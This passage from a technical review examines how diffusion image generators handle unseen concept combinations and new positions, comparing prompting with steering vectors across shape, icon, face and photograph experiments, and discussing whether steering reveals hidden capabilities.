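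Other experiments have found that models trained on fully correlated features can produce unseen combinations without steering. The clearest case is *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), which reports training diffusion models on two sets of images in which all the chosen features were fully correlated. One set showed simple shapes that varied in colour, orientation, scale and shape, and the other showed faces that varied in ethnicity, gender and age. Some samples from the trained models combined features in ways that the training images never did. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes the same effect, provided the models are "suitably trained", and uses the new images to make a group of classifiers rely on different features.

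These samples show that concepts always paired in training can sometimes appear separately in generated pictures. Kamb and Ganguli's theory makes this less surprising, since it describes how a network that fits imperfectly assembles new pictures from familiar parts. However, finding some mixtures among a model's samples is much easier than getting a particular one on request. A model might occasionally produce a red circle even if no caption reliably produces one.

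### Adding a few untied examples

The researchers then weakened the pairing by adding training images with blue triangles and squares at the back. Accuracy on those targets rose rapidly with the first additions, following the same kind of threshold pattern that they found for rare concepts.

Accuracy on red and green circles at the back also rose, with somewhat more variation, even though the researchers added no circles of any colour. The dataset stayed about the same size, so the share of blue circles could only shrink as the share of other blue shapes grew.

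Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model infers what a circle is from "what it is not". The earlier sums make this idea more exact. Blue squares in the training data show how much of a blue circle is due to blue, and the remainder must be due to the circle. That determines what a red circle looks like, and the same arithmetic gives green circles and blue triangles. Any one of these four missing combinations would be enough to determine the other three.

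The calculation explains why both kinds of target should improve together, but it cannot predict how many images that takes. In the calculation, one blue square is enough. In training, a single image out of 54,000 has little effect on the network's weights, and the network can fit a handful of exceptions without changing how it handles blue elsewhere. It therefore probably needs some minimum number of examples before both kinds of target improve.

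Developers who can still change the training data can add pictures of one missing pairing. This takes little effort and makes several other missing pairings easier to reach, whereas each steering vector in these experiments served a single target. It also requires no extra tools at generation time. Steering is useful for people who have a finished model and cannot retrain it.

### The same test with the front shape

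A result about blue circles at the back might depend on something specific to blue, circles or the back position, where another shape always hides part of the picture. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with red and triangle at the front. In the new training data, the front shape was red if and only if it was a triangle. They again averaged over six randomly chosen targets and started from prompts describing them.

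Adding training images with red circles and squares at the front sharply raised accuracy on such targets. Accuracy on triangles of other colours also improved for all three ways of asking, though with more variation than in the first experiment. The gain for the other tied concept is therefore not specific to circles and does not require a partly hidden shape.

Steering consistently beat prompting on the green and blue triangles, but the researchers do not make the same general claim for the red circles and squares. The second experiment therefore confirms the effect of adding untied examples more fully than it confirms the advantage of steering.

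Both experiments use the same dataset design, small U-Net and frozen text encoder. In both, the tied colour appears with every shape in the other position, so a vector may only have to transfer what the model learned there to the tied position. Tying blue to circles in both positions at once would remove this help.

### Men with hats

The researchers also tested on photographs of faces, which don't have this second position. Their balanced CelebA set has 4,000 images of each combination of gender and hat, with captions such as "a woman wearing a hat". They trained the same U-Net design on these images for 400 epochs, again with four seeds.

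With balanced data, the results resembled those for the shapes. Prompt-space steering was about as accurate as prompting, and h-space steering got worse as more concepts had to change. Women with hats were still harder to produce than the other three combinations. The researchers think this may reflect hidden biases in the photographs. CelebA has no labels for posture or lighting, for example, so a set balanced for gender and hats can still be unbalanced in other ways.

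They then tied "man" to "wearing a hat", so the training data contained only men with hats and women without them. With just two different captions, the network could treat each caption as a single label without learning what "man" or "hat" means on its own.

As the shapes would suggest, adding pictures of men without hats to the training data made accuracy on that combination rise suddenly. Accuracy on women with hats rose gradually, although the training data never included them at any stage of this test. For women with hats, steering was consistently more accurate than prompting.

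The comparison slightly favors steering over prompting, because the steering curve shows the better of two steering methods at each point. Suppose prompting and both steering methods all succeed half of the time. If chance moves each measured average by about 2.5 points, the higher of the two steering averages will be about 1.4 points above 50% on average, assuming they are independent. This advantage would grow if results differed more between trained models. It is too small to create a big gap by itself, but the two methods may also do well at different points, so a user who had to choose one in advance could do worse than the curve suggests.

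The two classifiers used for judging also make mistakes, labeling 94.6% of held-out images correctly for gender and 97.2% for hats. If their mistakes are independent, both labels are right for only about 92% of images. As with the shapes, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues plot the accuracies for always-paired training but don't give the exact numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the methods these errors could explain.

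The optimisation for faces was also much shorter than for the shapes, at 11 steps instead of 5,000 with the same learning rate of 0.02. If each step is a single adjustment, the optimiser can typically move each number in the vector by only about 0.2 in total, so the vector stays close to zero and steering makes only a small correction to the prompt. A longer search might have worked better or worse, so the face results do not measure the most that steering can achieve.

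Later work on CelebA steers toward a pair of attributes without using pictures of the pair. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a reusable signal for each attribute and adds these signals during generation. It generates blond men, who make up 1% of the training data, with 68.4% accuracy, 21.7 points higher than an earlier guidance method. Because 97% of the blond people in the data are women, the signal for "blond" can also carry some information about gender.

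Blond men are rare in that data, but they do appear, which makes a great difference to such a method. When every man in the training pictures wears a hat and no one else does, the labels "man" and "wearing a hat" apply to exactly the same pictures. Any signal computed by comparing pictures with and without one label would be identical to the signal for the other, so no way of adding the signals could produce a man without a hat. The information that separates the two has to come from elsewhere, such as the target pictures that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues supplied.

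## Concepts in positions they never occupied

In "a cat chasing a mouse", the cat and the mouse are the fillers of two roles, the chaser and the chased. Swapping the fillers gives "a mouse chasing a cat", which has the same words but needs a different picture. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that leading pre-trained generators default to the more common direction in such cases, which here is the cat chasing the mouse. Before today's image generators existed, researchers were already studying whether networks can put a familiar filler in an unfamiliar role. *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (2019) describes earlier networks that failed when a new assignment of fillers to roles broke a correlation in their training data, and identifies others that succeeded.

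In the overlapping shapes, the roles are "back" and "front". A positionally OOD request puts a concept in a role it never had in training.

### Completeness and balance

Chang and colleagues proposed two measures of how well a training set $\mathcal{D}$ covers its roles. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of concepts and let there be $M$ positions, such as top and bottom. The completeness of a position $p$ is the share of concepts that occur there at least once:

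$$\text{Completeness}(p, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\big|\{c \in \mathcal{C} : c \text{ occurs in position } p\}\big|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

The completeness of the whole training set is the average of the completeness at each position, weighted by how often that position occurs. When every picture has one top and one bottom, the two positions count equally.

Balance measures how evenly a concept divides its appearances between the positions. If $P(p \mid c)$ is the share of concept $c$'s appearances that are in position $p$, then

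$$\text{Balance}(c, \mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{p} P(p \mid c)\,\log P(p \mid c)$$

The sum is the entropy of the positions, and dividing by $\log M$ puts it between 0 and 1. The score is 1 for an icon that is on top half of the time and 0 for one that is always on top. The balance of the training set is the average of these scores over concepts, weighted by how often each concept appears.

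Take four icons, a cup, a key, a leaf and a star, stacked in pairs of two different icons. There are 12 possible pictures. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of six of them: the cup above each of the other three, the key above the leaf and the star, and the leaf above the star. The star is never on top and the cup is never at the bottom, so each position has three of the four icons and completeness is 75%. The cup and the star have a balance of 0. The key is on top in two of its three pairs and the leaf in one of its three, so both score

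$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.92$$

All four icons appear equally often, so the balance of the set is $(0 + 0.92 + 0.92 + 0)/4 = 0.46$. The table compares this set with two others.

| Training pairs | Coverage | Completeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six pairs above | 50% | 75% | 46% |
| The same six, plus star above cup | 58% | 100% | 86% |
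| Only cup above key, key above leaf, leaf above star, star above cup | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Adding one pair puts the cup and the star each in the position it had lacked. The ring of four pairs has the lowest coverage but the highest scores on both measures.

Each measure has a visual and a linguistic version, because a concept's position can be its place in the picture or in the sentence. For example, "a cup is on top of a key" and "a key is at the bottom of a cup" describe the same picture. If the cup is always on top but the captions use both forms equally, the cup is missing a visual position but no linguistic one. If the cup appears in both places but every caption names it first, it is missing only a linguistic position. Experimenters can therefore vary one kind of gap without the other. They can't do this with the overlapping shapes, because those captions always name the back shape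 first.

### Stacking icons in pairs

Chang and colleagues used between 30 and 90 Unicode icons, each named with a common noun. Every training picture showed two icons stacked vertically, with a caption stating which was on top or at the bottom. They trained U-Nets of about 350 million weights, with T5-Small as the text encoder, then tested them on all the arrangements missing from training. A generated picture counted as correct only if both icons were right. They varied the visual measures while keeping the linguistic ones perfect, and vice versa.

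Visual incompleteness, where some icons never appeared in one of the two places, lowered test accuracy the most. Accuracy never reached 100%, and for the smaller icon sets it levelled off below 50%. Imbalance alone, where every icon appeared in both places at least sometimes, also lowered accuracy when there were few icons. Adding icons largely fixed the problem for imbalanced data but helped little when data was incomplete. With complete and balanced data, the models reached perfect accuracy at every number of icons.

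Linguistic gaps mostly caused delays. Except with very few icons, the models still reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, but only well after they had learned the training pairs. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the training pairs looked right could mistake this delay for a permanent failure.

The accuracy for incomplete data combines requests that put an icon in a new position with requests that don't. In the six-pair example above, five of the six missing pictures put the cup at the bottom or the star on top, where they never appeared in training. The sixth, the leaf above the key, puts both icons in positions they have had before. A model that failed the first five requests and succeeded on the sixth would score 17%. An overall accuracy of 50% could therefore be consistent with a much lower accuracy on requests for new positions. Reporting the two kinds separately would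 show how much of the loss comes from new positions.

These failures can't be due to unfamiliar icons, because each network had learned what every icon looked like from pictures of single icons before the main training. The icons also didn't overlap, so the networks had to learn only which icon went where.

### Left and right in photographs

The researchers repeated the test on What'sUp, a collection of captioned photographs that each show two objects, such as a mug and a bowl. They drew smaller training sets from 308 photographs of 15 kinds of object arranged side by side. These sets differed in completeness and balance but had similar coverage. The networks had 470 million weights. An image classifier checked the left and right halves of each generated picture. People checked 144 of the pictures by hand and agreed with the classifier on all of them.

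| Completeness of the two positions | Balance | Accuracy, visual gaps | Accuracy, linguistic gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 63% | 18.75% | 57.14% |
| 80% and 73% | 77% | 19.52% | 60.00% |
| 87% and 87% | 75% | 25.93% | 62.04% |
| 100% and 100% | 73% | 10.17% | 62.71% |
| 100% and 100% | 80% | not reported | 65.04% |
| 100% and 100% | 88% | 28.50% | 67.29% |
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 48.64% | not reported |

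Chang and colleagues describe the visual results as a consistent trend, but the fourth row contradicts this. Its training set was complete, yet accuracy was only 10.17%, lower than with any of the three incomplete sets. The two best visual results come from complete sets with high balance, which is clearer evidence for balance than for completeness. With so few photographs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

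Comparing the two accuracy columns is also risky. If the researchers kept the other version of the measures perfect, as they did with the icons, the last row has neither gap and should have the highest accuracy in the table, but its 48.64% is below every result for linguistic gaps. The two series must differ in some way the measures don't capture, so the photographs can't show that visual gaps are worse than linguistic ones. The icons provide stronger evidence on this point.

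Of the generated pictures, 13.8% were correct and 41.9% had the right two objects in the wrong order. When a model drew both objects, it used the requested order only about a quarter of the time, while a model that ignored the order would get it right half the time. The most likely reason is that the training photographs often showed the same two objects in the opposite order, and the models repeated that arrangement.

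### Making a concept scarce in one position

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used their overlapping shapes to test the range from plenty of examples to none. They always asked for a red triangle behind a green square, and gradually removed training images that had one of these four concepts in its requested position: red at the back, a triangle at the back, green in front or a square in front.

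Accuracy fell slowly until the concept appeared in its slot in less than about 1% of the images, then fell steeply. Below this threshold, steering lost less accuracy than prompting, most noticeably for the front square.

At the threshold of one per cent, about 540 of the roughly 54,000 training images had red at the back. If the researchers thinned out the 18 combinations with red at the back evenly, each still had about 30 images, including the combination they asked the model to generate. Most of the curve therefore shows how well the model learns a rare combination from examples. Only the end point, where red never occurs at the back, tests whether the model can put red in a new position.

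Prompting failed at that end point, where the target is positionally OOD. Steering had moderate success in some cases. For the front square, steering in prompt space was accurate more than 50% of the time, although no training image had a square in front. In other cases, accuracy was close to zero for every method. All the tests used the same target, so success depended on which concept lost its position, but the order might differ for other targets.

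The researchers checked the threshold on the CelebA faces by reducing the number of people with hats and asking for a man wearing a hat. Accuracy again fell sharply when the share of images with hats dropped below about 1%. This result supports the threshold, but the experiment did not test concepts in new positions.

The similar thresholds are slightly puzzling, because red remained common in front as it became rare at the back, whereas hats disappeared from the face data altogether. If the models could easily apply what they learned about front shapes to back ones, they should have needed far fewer examples of red than of hats. The researchers give only approximate thresholds, and faces are harder to draw than shapes, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. But nothing in the results suggests that the front examples helped much with ordinary prompts.

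The threshold may also be a number of images rather than a percentage. For the faces, 1% of 16,000 is 160 images, compared with 540 for the shapes. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines its "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of images from which a text-to-image model can learn to imitate a concept such as an artist's style. In both experiments by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, the dataset stayed roughly the same size, so the share and the number of images always fell together. Repeating the shape experiment with half as many images in total would show which one matters. The drop would still come at 1% if it depends on the share, but at 2%, which would again be 540 images, if it depends on the number.

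### Why a new position may be hard

If a model's training images show squares only at the back, always partly hidden, it has to generate a complete square to place one at the front. The hidden part varies, so the images together show every edge and corner, and a network that assembles pictures from local patches might be able to join them. Moving a shape from front to back should be easier, because the training images show the whole shape and the model only has to leave part of it out.

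Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found no marked difference between the two directions. Their clearest success was the front square, even though it needs the assembly, possibly because the steering vector came from pictures of complete squares. The icon experiments also show that a model can fail in new positions without having to complete a hidden shape, since every icon was fully visible and the networks had been trained to draw it alone. Completing a partly hidden shape may add to the problem, but it can't fully explain it.

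Models also tend to learn spatial relations late. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained transformers on pictures of two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements, such as one shape above or to the lower left of the other. The models first learned the colours, then the shapes, then which colour belonged to which shape, and finally the arrangement.

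How the models handled the arrangement depended on the text encoder. When Wang and colleagues encoded each word as a fixed random vector plus its position in the sentence, the network divided the work between two attention heads, the attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. The first head used the relation word, such as "above", to mark a region of the canvas for the first object. The second, in a later layer, used this mark to draw the right shape there. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words lowered accuracy on arrangements from 67% to 33%. Such a network has a good chance of placing a shape in a position it never occupied in training, because marking a region doesn't depend on which shape will go there.

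With the pre-trained encoder T5-XXL, the relation was mixed into the vectors for the shape words. Hiding the relation words from the image network made little difference, while hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, colour pairings and arrangements by 50%. In the largest of these models, adding "the" before the second object lowered accuracy on arrangements from 80.8% to 49.8%, even though the model drew the right shapes slightly more often. When the same change was made for the model with random word vectors, accuracy on arrangements rose from 84.3% to 86.2%.

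This mixing could explain why prompts fail for new positions. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used T5-Small, a much smaller encoder of the same family. If it also mixes position into shape words, then "square" has one vector as the back shape and another as the front shape. A model trained without squares in front would never have trained on the second vector, so a prompt for a front square would contain a partly unfamiliar word. Chang and colleagues provide some evidence that T5-Small does mix in position. They trained a small classifier to read a noun's position, top or bottom, from its T5-Small vector, and it was right 93% to 97% of the time on nouns it hadn't trained on. With CLIP's text encoder, similar classifiers never did better than about 75%.

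The same idea suggests why steering in prompt space can help, since it replaces the unfamiliar vector with one that works. Wang and colleagues did something similar by hand. They subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for the second shape word and added three times the part for another direction. The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. The model had trained on these arrangements, though, so the result doesn't show that the same arithmetic would put a shape in a position it never occupied in training.

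The design of the image network also matters. Chang and colleagues report that their first experiments failed until they gave the network explicit information about each image patch's position. When they removed this information in a test with 30 icons, the network performed worse with every training set. They note that most open-source diffusion code omits it, and cite the Diffusers library, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used to build their U-Net. If that U-Net lacked the information, some of its failures with new positions may come from its design rather than the training data.

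Spatial relations can be difficult for models even when concepts appear in positions they occupied in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tested models as classifiers, including one built from a diffusion model, and found that all of them struggled to combine relations with objects. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, direction was the hardest property to recombine with colour, although every direction appeared with at least two colours in training. When a model fails to place a concept in a new position, this general difficulty may therefore be part of the cause.

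### Are new positions harder than tied concepts?

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the two situations differ. Prompting failed in both, but steering had moderate success with tied concepts, such as blue and circle at the back, while every method almost always failed on some positional targets.

This comparison is between an average and the worst cases. The result for tied concepts averages six targets, some of which may have failed completely. The positional results come from a single target with a different concept removed each time. The best of them, over 50% for the front square, may be about as good as the average for tied concepts.

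Apart from position, the gaps in the training data also differ in how many similar scenes they leave. The red triangle behind a green square has six neighbours, scenes that differ from it by exactly one concept. If red never appears at the back, only one of the six remains in training, the blue triangle behind a green square. One also remains if green never appears in front, and two remain if triangles never appear at the back or if squares never appear in front. When blue and circle are tied, every target scene keeps two or three of its six neighbours. A colour missing from one position therefore leaves the model the fewest similar scenes to learn from.

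However, the tie removes more combinations from the data, 24 compared with 18. If the number of missing combinations determined the difficulty, tied concepts would be harder.

A fairer test would ask for the same scene, a red triangle behind a green square, after training on each of two sets that differ as little as possible. The first set would have no squares in front. The second would have front squares only in the six scenes with no red at the back, no triangle at the back and no green in front. Both sets would leave out the requested scene and keep the same two neighbours. The scene would be positionally OOD for the first set and compositionally OOD for the second. If accuracy were much higher with the second set, the difference would come from having seen a square in front at all. Nobody seems to have run this test.

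The closest published evidence comes from the icon experiments, which used the same network and the same kind of request throughout. Models succeeded completely on new pairs when every icon had appeared equally often in both positions, but not when some icons had appeared in only one. For prompts, then, a new position is harder than an ordinary new pairing. It is still unknown whether a new position is also harder than separating tied concepts, and whether the prompt result holds for steering.

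### When more coverage helps

Chang and colleagues found that coverage predicted accuracy poorly on the icons. One of their training sets led to better results than four others that covered much more of the possible pairs. But in experiments by Jeong and colleagues and by Sethi and colleagues, accuracy generally rose with coverage.

The content of the additional combinations explains the disagreement. Suppose that 15 of 30 icons are always on top and the other 15 always at the bottom. The training set can then include up to 225 of the 870 possible pairs, or 26%, without any icon changing position. Completeness is 50% and balance is 0. Now suppose the icons stand in a circle and each one appears above the next three. This takes 90 pairs, or 10%, but every icon appears equally often in both positions. Adding pairs of the first kind raises coverage without putting any icon in a new position.

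When Jeong and colleagues removed whole diagonals in their colour task, every colour still appeared equally often on spheres and on cubes, so completeness and balance stayed at 100%. But accuracy on unseen pairs fell as each colour lost partners. Coverage mattered here because it determined how many partners each colour had.

Neither completeness nor balance measures how many different partners a concept has. In the ring of four icons, the cup is always above the key and no other icon is ever above the key, so the two are tied as firmly as blue and circle were. Yet the ring scores perfectly on both measures. The tie between blue and circle doesn't show up in the scores either. With the colours as concepts and back and front as positions, that training set scores 100% for completeness and about 97% for balance, and prompting still failed. Good scores on both measures therefore don't ensure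 that a model can produce the missing combinations.

New training images should help more if they show a concept in a role it hasn't had before, or paired with a new concept in a familiar role, than if they do neither. Judging by the scarcity experiments, a handful of such images may not be enough.

Ordinary image collections have many of these gaps. Chang and colleagues searched the captions of Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, for relations between top and bottom, and found 3,003 concepts with a visual completeness of 67%. Since each concept occurs in at least one of the two positions, this means about two thirds occur in only one. The 872 concepts that occur in both positions still had a balance of only 38%.

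## Does successful steering show that the model already had the ability?

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues take their results on tied concepts as a sign that prompting understates "a model's full capabilities". On this view, the trained network could draw a blue square at the back all along, and the prompt was at fault. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The weights stay frozen, so steering teaches the network nothing.
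2. Adding one constant vector makes the network draw the combination.
3. The vector could not have supplied the combination itself.

If all three claims hold, the ability was already in the weights and the prompt failed to elicit it. The experiments support the claim that a vector can produce the combination, at least with moderate accuracy. The claim that the vector did not supply the combination is much less certain, because the researchers computed the vector from pictures of that same combination.

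The answer also depends on what "ability" means. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, define a capability without regard to how anyone asks for the result. By this definition, a model trained on large red circles can alter colour if there is some way to make it draw large blue ones. They compare this to a bilingual person who normally speaks one language but is still competent in the other.

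Under a definition this broad, any successful intervention proves a capability, whatever the intervention contains. A printer would count as capable of producing blue squares because it can print a file of one, even though it has learned nothing about blue or squares. Steering can show what a network learned only if the vector doesn't supply the content of the image, as the file does for the printer.

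### How much the vector could carry

The steering vector is large enough that it could carry information about the target. It has 5,120 numbers in prompt space and 8,192 in h-space, which is 42% and 67% of the 12,288 values in a 64-by-64 image with three colour channels. The pictures are also simple enough that eight numbers describe one almost completely, giving the two shapes, their colours and the coordinates of their centres.

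Freezing the model's weights is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model already had the ability. Adding a constant to a layer's output has the same effect as giving that layer extra adjustable weights, known as biases. Fitting a vector in h-space therefore amounts to training 8,192 new weights on pictures of the target combination while keeping the other 3.7 million fixed. If a model drew blue squares after someone fine-tuned a few thousand of its own weights on them, we would hesitate to say that it could draw them before.

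The vector probably doesn't store one particular picture, because the shapes' positions vary between the target pictures and a single stored scene would fit most of them badly. The best constant vector has to capture what the pictures have in common, but that is the combination, which is the information in question.

Prompt-space steering was more accurate than h-space steering on the tied concepts. If steering worked mainly by supplying a picture for the network to reproduce, h-space steering should have been more accurate, because its vector is larger and acts at fixed places in the image. The result gives some support to the idea that the network does more than reproduce a supplied picture.

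### Captions that leave out a concept

The best evidence that a vector cannot add just any concept comes from Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, who trained models on pictures that showed all four factors, with captions that left out one or more of them. To leave out the back colour, they shortened "a red triangle behind a green square" to "a triangle behind a green square". To leave out a shape, they replaced its name with the word "shape". Some models trained on captions that described only the front object's shape, or only its shape and colour, and others trained on empty captions.

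They then prompted each model for ten randomly chosen combinations, using full descriptions that included the factors the training captions had left out. Steering instead started from a prompt in the style of the training captions, and a vector derived from target pictures of the complete combination had to supply the missing factors.

Steering did better than prompting in every case, and it did best in prompt space, but accuracy still fell quickly as the captions described fewer factors. With fewer than two factors described, average accuracy was below 30%. A breakdown of one model's results shows that it usually got the described factors right. On a factor missing from the captions, prompting was close to chance and steering was only slightly better.

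The chance level depends on which factors are missing. The table shows how often a model would be right if it drew every described factor correctly and picked the rest at random from the combinations in the dataset.

| Missing from the captions | Possible completions | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | 2 | 50% |
| One shape | 3 | 33% |
| Back colour and back shape | 6 | 17% |
| Everything except the front shape | 18 | 6% |
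| Everything | 54 | 2% |

The shapes never share a colour, so a missing colour has only two possible values. When the captions describe only the front shape, accuracy is "below 30%", but the table shows that a figure just under 30% would still be about five times the chance level. Steering may therefore have added something even with very poor captions, although it was far from reliable.

Shorter captions have fewer tokens, which made the prompt-space vectors smaller, so having too few adjustable numbers could have caused the failures. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with full descriptions as starting prompts, which kept the vector the same size for every model, and the results hardly changed.

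This is a good reply to the worry about the target pictures. If a vector could add whatever those pictures show, it should have added the missing colour or shape. It was trained on just as many pictures and had just as many adjustable numbers, but it mostly failed. So when steering succeeds with tied concepts, something about the trained network must contribute.

However, these models could draw the requested combinations. Their training pictures included all 54, and when a model that picks the back colour at random draws a triangle behind a green square, the triangle will be red about half the time. The models lacked a way for an outside input to control the colour. Steering can therefore fail even when a network can draw the combination, so a failed attempt is poor evidence that the ability is missing.

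The likely reason is that the network learns from captions which parts of a picture depend on the text. If no caption ever gives the back colour, nothing in training connects the text to that colour, and the random starting noise determines it instead. Adding a vector to the text then has little effect on that colour. In the tied data, every caption named both colours and both shapes, so the network did learn to respond to colour and shape words.

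The reply is therefore only partly successful. It shows that a vector needs a working connection between the input and the picture. But where one exists, as it does for blue and for squares, the vector could still carry information from the target pictures through it, and the caption experiments do not test for this.

### The same failure in photographs

The result on the CelebA faces was similar. The researchers replaced "a woman wearing a hat" with "a woman" or "a person wearing a hat", or removed the caption. Accuracy was about 50% with one factor missing and about 25% with both missing, which are the chance levels for two and four options.

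A vector with no effect would also produce these averages. Suppose a model draws hats on 20% of its women. Steering that changes nothing would succeed 20% of the time when the target has a hat and 80% of the time when it doesn't, which averages to 50% whatever the model's preference. But the search for these vectors was as short as in the other face experiments, so a longer search might have found better ones.

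The researchers also tried to steer Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward people walking left, using 200 pictures. They chose this target because captions rarely give a direction. In the English captions of the training data, "walking" appears more than 3.4 million times but "walking left" only 431 times. Steering often left the person's position almost unchanged. Sometimes it turned the person left, and sometimes right, although none of the 200 pictures showed anyone walking right. This fits the explanation about captions, but it is weaker evidence than the results with shapes because nobody controlled this model's training data.

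### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence for hidden abilities, because their interventions did not require pictures of the target. They trained small U-Nets on data that included 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue circles.

The models took four numbers instead of captions, three for the amounts of red, green and blue and one for the size. In one version of the data, "red" was about (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and "blue" about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so the two colours were hard to tell apart. In another version, the colours differed much more.

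Varying the contrast let the researchers test what they call the concept signal, which measures how strongly the picture changes when a concept changes. If a program $\mathcal{G}$ draws a picture from a list of concept values $z$, the signal for the $i$-th concept is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Colour has a strong signal when red and blue look very different, and size has a strong signal when the large circles are much larger than the small ones. The models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger. This makes sense because getting a concept wrong increases the training loss more when it changes more of the picture.

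The signal also determined the early mistakes. A model asked for a small blue circle at first drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, meaning that the model treats an unseen request like the training combination that matches it on the concept with the stronger signal. Later in training, the outputs shifted quite suddenly toward the requested combination.

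The researchers suspected that the network had already learned to handle colour and size separately by this turn, before ordinary requests worked. To check, they saved copies of the models during training and tried two interventions on each. One, which they call overprompting, was to exaggerate the request. If blue had been (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in training, they asked for bluer values, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

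The other intervention changed the request after the network had converted it into an internal vector $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ is the component of $h$ along the network's direction for a strong blue, and $h_{\text{large}}$ is the component along its direction for a large size. The researchers found both directions by feeding the network extreme values of one concept. They tried four values each for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

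In all five runs, both interventions consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary requests worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs, but not at all in the others during the time tested. Before the turn, both interventions failed, as did stronger classifier-free guidance.

### What the interventions could have supplied

The interventions contain far less information than a steering vector. Even if the researchers picked the best of the 16 settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each time, that choice would add only four bits, enough to answer four yes-or-no questions. Four bits can't describe a small blue circle to a network that has learned nothing about one. The failures before the turn matter just as much, because they show that the same intervention does not work on every network. The claim that the ability was in the weights is therefore much stronger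 here than for the blue squares.

The scores may still overstate how complete the hidden ability was. The overprompting score is the best result from five requests, including the ordinary one, so apart from chance it could never be lower than the score for ordinary prompting. The classifier also had to choose between red and blue. If a network drew a purplish circle for an ordinary request and a slightly bluer one for an exaggerated request, the classifier's label could change from red to blue. That network would have been partly able to draw the combination, and the exaggeration would have made up the difference. The sudden change at about the same step in every run suggests that something more than this happened, but it doesn't rule out this effect.

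Park and colleagues also tested whether the delay came from the part of the network that processes the prompt. They took this part from the fully trained model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. In some runs, copies saved from about the time the interventions started to work onward could then draw small blue circles. In those runs, the image-drawing part was apparently ready, but the network had not yet learned to give it the right input. In other runs the transplant did not help, so this explanation doesn't hold for every model.

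Incomplete labels widened the gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, hid the colour label on some of the red triangles, and then asked for blue triangles. As they hid more labels, the requested blue triangles turned purple and finally red. With half of the labels hidden, exaggerated requests reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests were still failing in three of five runs after 2,000. As in the experiments with incomplete captions, missing labels weakened control over the picture, but here exaggerated requests could still overcome the problem.

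### A passing gap and a lasting one

In these results, as in those on tied concepts, an intervention works where a prompt fails, but the training data differ. Park and colleagues' models saw blue and red circles of the same size, and large and small circles of the same colour. Each concept's effect is therefore visible on its own, which leaves only one natural answer for a small blue circle. This is why an ordinary prompt can start to work later in training, as it did in some runs.

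Because blue is tied to circle in training, the data don't determine how the network should respond to a prompt for a blue square, and further training gives it no particular push toward the correct response. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested their models at the end of training, after 70 passes through the data, and do not report how the gap developed. There is little reason to expect that it would have closed by itself.

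The hidden ability in the circle experiments also has a clear origin, which the tied case lacks. A network can learn a separate direction for blue by comparing large red circles with large blue ones. If the network in the tied case has a separate direction for blue at the back, it must have learned it some other way, perhaps from the front shapes, where blue was not tied to anything.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because steering can work long before ordinary prompts do, even when the training data determine the right answer. Park and colleagues trained a model on faces of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats. Ordinary prompts for women with hats still failed after two million training steps, but intervening on the internal vector produced them, with accuracy rising at about 500,000 steps. In a similar task where smiling women were the held-out combination, the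 model's images turned toward the requested combination in the same way but did not fully reach it within two million steps.

Nobody knows whether those gaps would have closed with more training. Still, they show that prompts can fail to produce much of what a network is able to draw, and that this can happen with photographs and without any target pictures. They don't establish this for two concepts that appear only together in training.

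### Starting from a single picture

Another approach reduces the target pictures to one. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, start from one image of an unseen combination and look for related pictures that the model already treats as probable. They keep the weights frozen and proceed as follows:

1. Add different amounts of noise to the image.
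2. From each noisy version, follow the model's score toward more probable pictures until it reaches a local peak. The picture at a peak is free of noise, and the researchers call it a prototype.
3. Choose three prototypes that together match the original image well, even if each one matches only some of the pixels.
4. Blend them pixel by pixel, giving more weight to whichever prototype matches the original best at that pixel.
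5. Use the blend to guide the generation of new pictures, in place of a label.

The test used images of coloured digits, with ten digits, four digit colours and four background colours. The training set included 120 of the 160 combinations, leaving out four pairings of digit colour and background, such as cyan on deep red, for every digit. Each digit colour still appeared with three backgrounds, so none was tied to a single background.

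The researchers compared the generated images with other real images of the same combination. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the real ones, recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover, and the F1 score combines the two. They also tested simpler methods, including one that used the starting image with a fixed amount of random variation and no prototypes.

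| Method | F1, coloured digits | F1, faces |
|---|---|---|
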